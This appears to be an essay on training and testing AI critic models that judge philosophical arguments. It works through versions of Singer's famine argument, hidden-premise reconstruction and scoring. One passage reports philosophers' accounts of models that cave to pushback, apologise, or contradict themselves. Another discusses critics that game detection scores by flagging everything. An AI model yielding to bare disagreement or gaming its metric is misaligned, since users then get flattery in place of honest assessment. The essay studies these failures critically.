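A trainer who used only versions B and D would give full marks to a critic that ignores premises. Adding version C would lower that critic's score, but a critic could handle version C by checking facts and still miss the problem in version A. Only the comparison between A and D requires a critic to distinguish a principle that many informed people reject from one that few reject.

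A few people would reject version D too, such as those who think that nobody owes strangers anything. A short note about that view would do no harm. But a critic that responds to A and D in the same way has missed the difference between them.

A real training set would need hundreds of such groups, mostly built from arguments less famous than Singer's. The trainer should reword the sound versions as heavily as the faulty ones, so that the model can't identify the faulty ones from signs of editing. All versions of an argument should go in the same set, either training or test.

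### What should trainers add to planted slips?

The easiest addition to the training data is more premises with undisputed flaws, such as false figures, misreported sources and overstatements. These would teach a critic to check premises, but not how to handle a premise that competent people defend.

Critic models can learn that from rated objections, but rating them takes experts' time, and the ratings are least precise in the middle range, where good objections to contested premises tend to fall.

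The third option is to keep the judges' disagreements instead of discarding them. Suppose five judges who accept Singer's conclusion and five who reject it each say whether various parts of the text are flawed. These are invented results:

| Part of the text | Supporters who call it a flaw | Opponents who call it a flaw | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final step of version B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Undisputed flaw |
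| Premise 2 of version C | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Undisputed flaw |
| Premise 3 of version A | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | Contested premise |
| A vaguely worded sentence | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Judges read it differently |
| Premise 1 of version A | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Acceptable premise |

If a label required a unanimous vote, the last three rows would get none, and Singer's principle would be treated the same as the claim that starvation is bad. Recording the overall share of votes is better, but premise 3 and the vague sentence would both get 40%. The trainer can tell them apart only by also recording what each judge thinks of the conclusion.

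Split labels show that people disagree, but not whether they have good reasons. If the opponents had all misread premise 3, the votes would look the same. Trainers therefore need ratings as well, at least for premises that split the judges. The most efficient mixture is probably many undisputed flaws of both kinds, split labels for every premise in a smaller set of arguments, and expert ratings only for objections to contested premises.

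No set of labels will cover every objection a critic raises. Penalising unlabelled objections discourages good ones that nobody anticipated, and ignoring them lets the critic flag everything without penalty. A trainer could instead send a random tenth of the unlabelled objections to raters and multiply the resulting rewards and penalties by ten. The critic's average reward would then be the same as if raters had judged them all, though the rewards would vary more from one text to the next.

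### Can models learn to find hidden premises?

The examples so far include all their premises, but real authors often leave some unstated. A critic must detect that an argument depends on an unstated premise before it can challenge that premise.

In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write out arguments in full, including unstated premises. Their dataset, Arguinas, contains 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, newspaper columns and similar sources, more than half of them written by language models. The average argument needed about eight premises, of which about 41% were implicit, so a critic that looked only at stated premises would have missed about three per argument.

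Ryu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a logic program to produce the reconstructions:

1. The model looks for fallacies, because an argument with a formal fallacy should stay invalid.
2. It lists the premises and the conclusion, and marks the premises that it had to supply.
3. It translates them into logical formulas.
4. For arguments without a formal fallacy, the logic program checks whether the conclusion follows and removes any premise that no proof of it uses.
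5. The model translates the formulas back into English and judges whether the result is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. If not, it tries again.

One example is the argument that abortion is like contraception because both prevent the development of a potential human being, so anyone who allows one should allow the other. The model first supplied the premise that any two practices with this feature deserve the same treatment. The conclusion followed, but the model rejected this version because the premise would also cover celibacy, which the author clearly didn't have in mind. The second version covered only contraception and abortion.

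A critic needs this kind of restraint because it could easily refute the sweeping premise without affecting the actual argument. But if a premise covers only contraception and abortion, the critic can ask why it applies to those two practices and not to others. An author who can't answer may need the sweeping premise after all.

The first step also matters for version B, which a model could repair through charitable reading by adding Singer's original premise 3. Version B affirms the consequent, which is a formal fallacy, so a model that follows this procedure and recognises the fallacy should judge the argument invalid instead of repairing it.

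Ryu and colleagues then tested whether training on these reconstructions made small Qwen models better at seven other tasks. They trained two base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, first on Arguinas and then on each task. This beat every alternative on six of the seven tasks, though often by less than one percentage point over the next-best method. They also trained two instruction-tuned models on Arguinas without training them on the seven tasks. One improved on five tasks and the other on six.

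The table shows three of the tasks. For the base models, the first score in each cell comes from training on the task alone.

| Model | Choosing the hidden premise | Legal reasoning | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 86.5 → 90.8 | 47.2 → 58.5 | 74.1 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 91.7 → 92.6 | 54.7 → 62.9 | 84.5 → 85.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.7 → 73.8 | 65.4 → 61.8 | 81.3 → 81.1 |
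| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.0 → 74.3 | 60.2 → 61.7 | 69.4 → 73.1 |

All four models got better at choosing the hidden premise, which is encouraging. But the task is the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, on which BERT once did well by detecting words such as "not", and some of the improvement could come from similar cues. The task also gives the model two candidate premises, while a critic has to find the premise on its own.

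None of the seven tasks requires a model to identify which premise of an argument is doubtful. The results support reconstruction as preparation for criticism, not as a substitute for it, because a model could list premise 3 correctly without identifying any objection to it.

One finding counts against just adding more planted flaws to the training data. In 297 of the arguments in Arguinas, GPT-5.2 inserted one of 25 kinds of fallacy, such as the quantifier shift or the personal attack. Learning to reconstruct these arguments made the base model worse on the other tasks, so Ryu and colleagues left them out of the main training. They think this happened because the other tasks mostly contain arguments without fallacies. The finding is weak evidence about critics, since the models were learning to restate fallacies rather than object to them, but it is another reason to include plenty of sound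 arguments. None of the 25 kinds is a doubtful principle, which suggests that this dataset also neglects contested premises.

### What should a critic report?

A critic that has found something wrong still has to say what sort of problem it is. Four verdicts would cover most cases:

- **Does not follow.** The premises could all be true without supporting the conclusion. The critic should describe such a case, as in the world where people have duties only to their own children.
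- **False.** The critic should give the evidence. This verdict also has to cover premises that are unreasonable to accept as stated, such as the claim that nobody without a degree gets a good job.
- **Disputed and load-bearing.** Informed people reject the premise, and the argument needs it. The critic should give their best reason and explain how much of the conclusion would survive if they were right.
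- **No serious fault.** The critic looked and found nothing that should change the reader's mind about the argument.

With separate verdicts, the reader can tell whether a criticism points to a mistake or to a question she has to answer for herself. She can also check each verdict in the way that suits it, by following the logic, looking up a fact or weighing an objection.

The third verdict depends on whether the argument needs the premise, and the simplest test is to delete it. If the remaining premises still support the conclusion, the argument doesn't need it. Deleting any one of version A's three premises leaves the conclusion unsupported, so the test can't identify the contested one. It only rules out irrelevant premises, such as a remark about the cyclone that made the refugees' situation worse.

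The logic program in Arguinas works slightly differently, removing a premise only if no proof of the conclusion uses it. If an author gives two independent reasons and either would be enough, the program keeps both. Yet neither is load-bearing, because the argument would still work without it. A critic has to delete them one at a time, and should then say that an opponent would need to defeat both.

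The result also depends on how the argument is translated into formulas. One premise in the passage on abortion is that the analogy with contraception is even closer for the morning-after pill. The program deleted this premise because the model had translated it into a formula that connected with nothing else. In another translation, the pill might have been an intermediate case that made the analogy more believable.

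After deleting the premise, the critic should replace it with the strongest claim that the opponent would accept and check what conclusion still follows. For version A, that claim could be the principle in version D, which still supports a duty to give, though a smaller one.

### How can a critic tell a doubtful premise from a merely disputable one?

Argumentation theorists look for weak points in arguments by asking critical questions. A critical question is one whose answer could defeat an argument of a certain type. The philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued common patterns of everyday argument and listed the critical questions for each.

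One pattern of argument is practical reasoning, in which someone has a goal, an action would achieve it, and so the action ought to happen. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, give the example of raising the minimum wage to make the economy fairer. A critic can ask whether that goal conflicts with others, whether another action would achieve it better, what else would happen, and whether the action is possible at all.

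Singer's argument fits this pattern fairly well. Asking about conflicting goals leads to the affluent person's own interests, and so to something like Arthur's objection, even if the critic has never encountered it. Asking about other consequences leads to the worry that aid props up bad governments. A critic with a list of such questions is less likely to stop after checking that the conclusion follows from the premises.

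The danger is that one can ask these questions about every argument. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) addressed this in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* by having annotators sort nearly 5,000 questions about 220 real texts into three groups. A question was useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the text, unhelpful if it was relevant but unlikely to do so, and invalid if, for example, it was general enough to fit any text. The annotators rated about 61% useful.

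The two annotators, who specialised in detecting misinformation, had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.19 in the first trial round and 0.26 in the second. In the third round they had to give a reason whenever they judged a question unhelpful or invalid, and agreement rose to 0.54. Practice and clearer definitions may also have helped, but requiring a reason adds little work and should help with objections too.

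The 11 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier and given only simple instructions, wrote useful questions less than 57% of the time on average. Systems designed for the task did nearly ten points better. About half of the questions from the Qwen2.5 models followed one of two templates, which asked how a speaker addresses some issue or what evidence the speaker gives for a claim. This repetition matters for critics because a critic can ask for evidence for any premise without examining the premise.

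The earlier study found that questions from Walton's lists are mostly about how premises relate to each other, while the questions models generate themselves are more often requests for evidence or definitions. A trainer who wants a critic to raise both kinds of question could therefore use both sources.

After a critic asks a question, it has to decide whether the argument contains a good enough answer. It can apply the philosopher Trudy Govier's standard for a good argument, which *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) summarizes. The premises must be acceptable, meaning reasonable to believe, and relevant to the conclusion, and together they must provide adequate grounds for it.

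Premise 1 meets the first condition even though a moral sceptic rejects it. The claim that £5 can feed nine million people does not, however many people sincerely believe it. Premise 3 is harder to judge because it is reasonable for someone who finds the drowning-child case convincing and thinks morality requires strict impartiality, but perhaps not for someone with good reason to think otherwise. The best verdict is then that the argument depends on a disputed premise, along with the considerations that would make that premise reasonable or unreasonable to believe.

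Henselmans and colleagues used these standards to test nine models on 200 moral dilemmas without agreed answers. They identified which of Walton's patterns each model's reasoning followed and asked the model the matching critical questions. Two AI judges then scored its replies to these questions for acceptability, relevance and grounds. Because the judges assessed how well a model defended its answer rather than which answer it gave, a utilitarian and someone who puts duties first could both score well.

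The models mostly did well, and when they failed, it was usually because they gave insufficient reasons. Their premises may have been better than their inferences, or the AI judges may accept fluent moral premises too easily, which is the skew a trainer would be trying to detect. In 89.6% of cases, the two judges agreed on whether an answer failed, but two models can miss the same flaws. Anyone using this method to train critics would need people with different moral views to check the acceptability scores.

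### Would careful reports be too neutral to be useful?

A critic that sorts every premise by who disputes it might tell the reader only that opinions differ. Ye, Moore and colleagues heard this complaint about language models when they interviewed 21 professional philosophers at American universities about their work and their experience with the models (*Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, 2024). None thought the models could reliably help with serious critical thinking. The philosophers called them "bland", "anodyne" and "cowardly", and said the models tried to see all sides of a question and made every side uninteresting.

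These interviews took place when GPT-4 was among the best models, so they are poor evidence about current models. But the complaint applies to any critic that calls a premise disputed instead of assessing it. Training could encourage this, because a comment like "some philosophers reject premise 3" is true and unlikely to annoy raters on either side of the dispute.

The critic can avoid both blandness and false certainty by judging how strong an objection is instead of whether the conclusion is true. For example, it could say that Arthur gives a serious reason against having to give until we would sacrifice something comparably important, but hardly any reason against giving up a few luxuries. Someone who sides with Singer could accept that judgment, and readers may still learn something from it.

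The philosophers also found that models gave in too easily. Several had talked a model into contradicting itself, and one described how it apologised without seeming to appreciate its mistake. A critic that withdraws an objection as soon as the author complains is useless when a weak argument has a confident author. Henselmans and colleagues point out that refusing to retract, whatever the counterargument, makes discussion just as pointless. A trainer could test for both problems by answering the critic's report on version B once with "I disagree" and once with an additional premise and an explanation of why the conclusion now follows. The critic should keep its verdict after the bare disagreement, but after the explanation it should accept that the new argument is valid and turn to the new premise.

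### How should a test report its results?

Suppose a critic catches 95% of inferential errors and 5% of premise defects. On a test with 80 inferential errors and 20 premise defects, it catches 76 + 1 = 77 of the 100 flaws. On a test with 20 inferential errors and 80 premise defects, it catches 19 + 4 = 23, so the same critic scores 54 points lower.

A second critic that catches 60% of both kinds of flaw would score 60% on either test. It would look clearly worse than the skewed critic on the first test and much better on the second. If planted flaws in philosophy are mostly slips of inference, developers who pick the critic with the highest average score will tend to pick the skewed one.

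Tests should therefore report a separate detection rate for each kind of flaw. Even "premise defect" is too broad a category, because a critic that catches every wrong figure but no doubtful principle would appear mediocre at judging premises in general, so contested premises need their own count.

Reporting separate catch rates for slips and premise defects requires more texts. If a critic catches half of all premise defects, a test with 20 of them could report anything from about 28% to 72%. With 200, the range narrows to roughly 43% to 57%. A test with 80 slips and 20 premise defects therefore gives a less precise rate for premise defects, which matter most here. The two kinds of planted flaw also have to be similarly serious and hard to notice. Otherwise the critic may seem worse at premises only because the premise defects were better hidden.

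A critic that flags everything would score well on detection rate alone, so a test also needs strong arguments like version D. The report should give the share of these strong arguments in which the critic claims to find a serious fault, and count notes about disagreement separately.

One can also score versions A and D as a pair, and give the critic credit only if it raises a good objection to the principle in A and reports no serious fault in D. Suppose the critic's answers to the two versions are independent:

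| Critic | Objects to the principle in A | Reports a fault in D | Gets the pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores premises | 5% | 5% | about 5% |
| Flags almost everything | 90% | 90% | 9% |
| Discriminates fairly well | 70% | 10% | 63% |

Both bad critics have pair scores below 10%, although their detection rates on version A are 85 points apart. A reader can tell from the pair score that a critic is faulty, but needs the separate rates to tell which error it makes.

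Someone also has to decide whether an objection is good. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked models to label critical questions directly as useful, unhelpful or invalid, the models' agreement with people never exceeded 0.1. Matching new questions to ones that people had already labelled worked much better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agreement with human matching was 0.57, though many new questions had no match. Current models judge objections better than these did, but a test of contested premises should still compare new objections with ones that people have rated, and people should judge any that have no match.

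### Does success on planted flaws show success at philosophy?

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish a true task, which developers want a model to do, from a training proxy, which is related but easier to train for. In their example, the true task is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is predicting the results of existing honesty tests.

A critic's true task is to point readers to the most serious weaknesses in an argument, whatever they are. Finding planted flaws is a proxy for that task. The versions of Singer's argument together are a better proxy than version B alone, but they are still a proxy because someone chose the weaknesses in advance.

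Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers who can't evaluate the true task can't directly measure whether success on a proxy carries over to it. They suggest either understanding generalisation well enough to predict it or getting better at evaluating the true task. The second is already partly possible for critics, since experts can rate objections to unaltered arguments. Developers could therefore train a critic on planted flaws and use the rated objections only for testing. If scores on planted flaws keep rising while the ratings stay flat, the training has stopped improving the critic's objections to unaltered arguments.

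Bowkis and colleagues also suggest experimenting on tasks that are easy for specialists to judge but hard for everyone else. For example, logicians could mark the faults in a set of technical arguments, and researchers could then test which style of report helps readers untrained in logic find them. That would be a good way to choose between formats, but it wouldn't show whether the same format helps with a premise that specialists dispute.

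It is unclear whether skills learned on questions with known answers carry over to philosophy. The main alternative is to train models to imitate human reasoning, or to produce arguments that people find convincing. Such a model might reason faster than people, but it would tend to share their blind spots. Practice on questions with known answers offers a way to do better, because trainers can find out which habits of argument lead people to false conclusions on those questions. A critic that has learned to spot when a term shifts meaning in arguments about history or medicine could then look for the same flaw in an argument about free will.

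Humans are an encouraging precedent. Natural selection favored our ancestors for solving practical problems, not for good philosophy, yet the resulting intelligence made people far better at philosophy than chimpanzees. Cultures have probably also kept some habits of reasoning because those habits worked on practical problems.

But some errors may occur only in philosophy, where practice in other fields would never reveal them. An imaginary case may seem convincing because of an irrelevant detail, and no experiment will later show that the resulting moral judgment was false. Philosophy may also require abilities that empirical questions don't exercise. The human precedent shows that a lot carries over, but it doesn't rule this out. Singer and Arthur both benefited from what carries over and still disagreed about premise 3.

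Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. By "human-like" he means the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection. He expects training in related skills to help, including logic and mathematics, the analytic reasoning used in law, and the calibration and humility of good forecasters. He suggests that much of philosophy may just be clear, general conceptual reasoning combined with logical constraints, consistency with the evidence, and rules of thumb, such as a preference for simple theories, that have worked in fields with more objective answers.

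That is plausible for much of a critic's job. Finding the hidden premise, deleting it to see what depends on it, and noticing that a principle also covers celibacy take the same skills in law as in ethics. A lawyer who challenges a broad reading of a statute by describing an absurd case it would cover does roughly what a critic of premise 3 would do. Forecasters learn not to sound surer than they are, which should also help with over-flagging.

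Weighing an objection is different because, as Carlsmith himself says, philosophy, and especially ethics, never provides the empirical feedback that forecasting eventually does. Learning which views philosophers come to agree on does not by itself show whether those views are right. He also thinks that some philosophical questions, particularly in ethics, may have no objectively correct answer, in which case training a model on subjects that do have one might not lead it to reason about ethics as people would want.

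Carlsmith distinguishes the ability to do good philosophy from the disposition to do it, and expects sufficiently advanced models to have the ability by default. If so, the choice of planted flaws would mainly affect which objections a future critic raised, not which ones it was able to raise. He recommends collecting excellent examples of philosophical reasoning, especially from people who have to extend a concept or principle to a new case as it comes up, instead of relying on the theoretical arguments in most academic papers. For a critic, that might mean recording how a good philosophy tutor responds to a student's essay, including which disputable premises the tutor reads and decides not to challenge.
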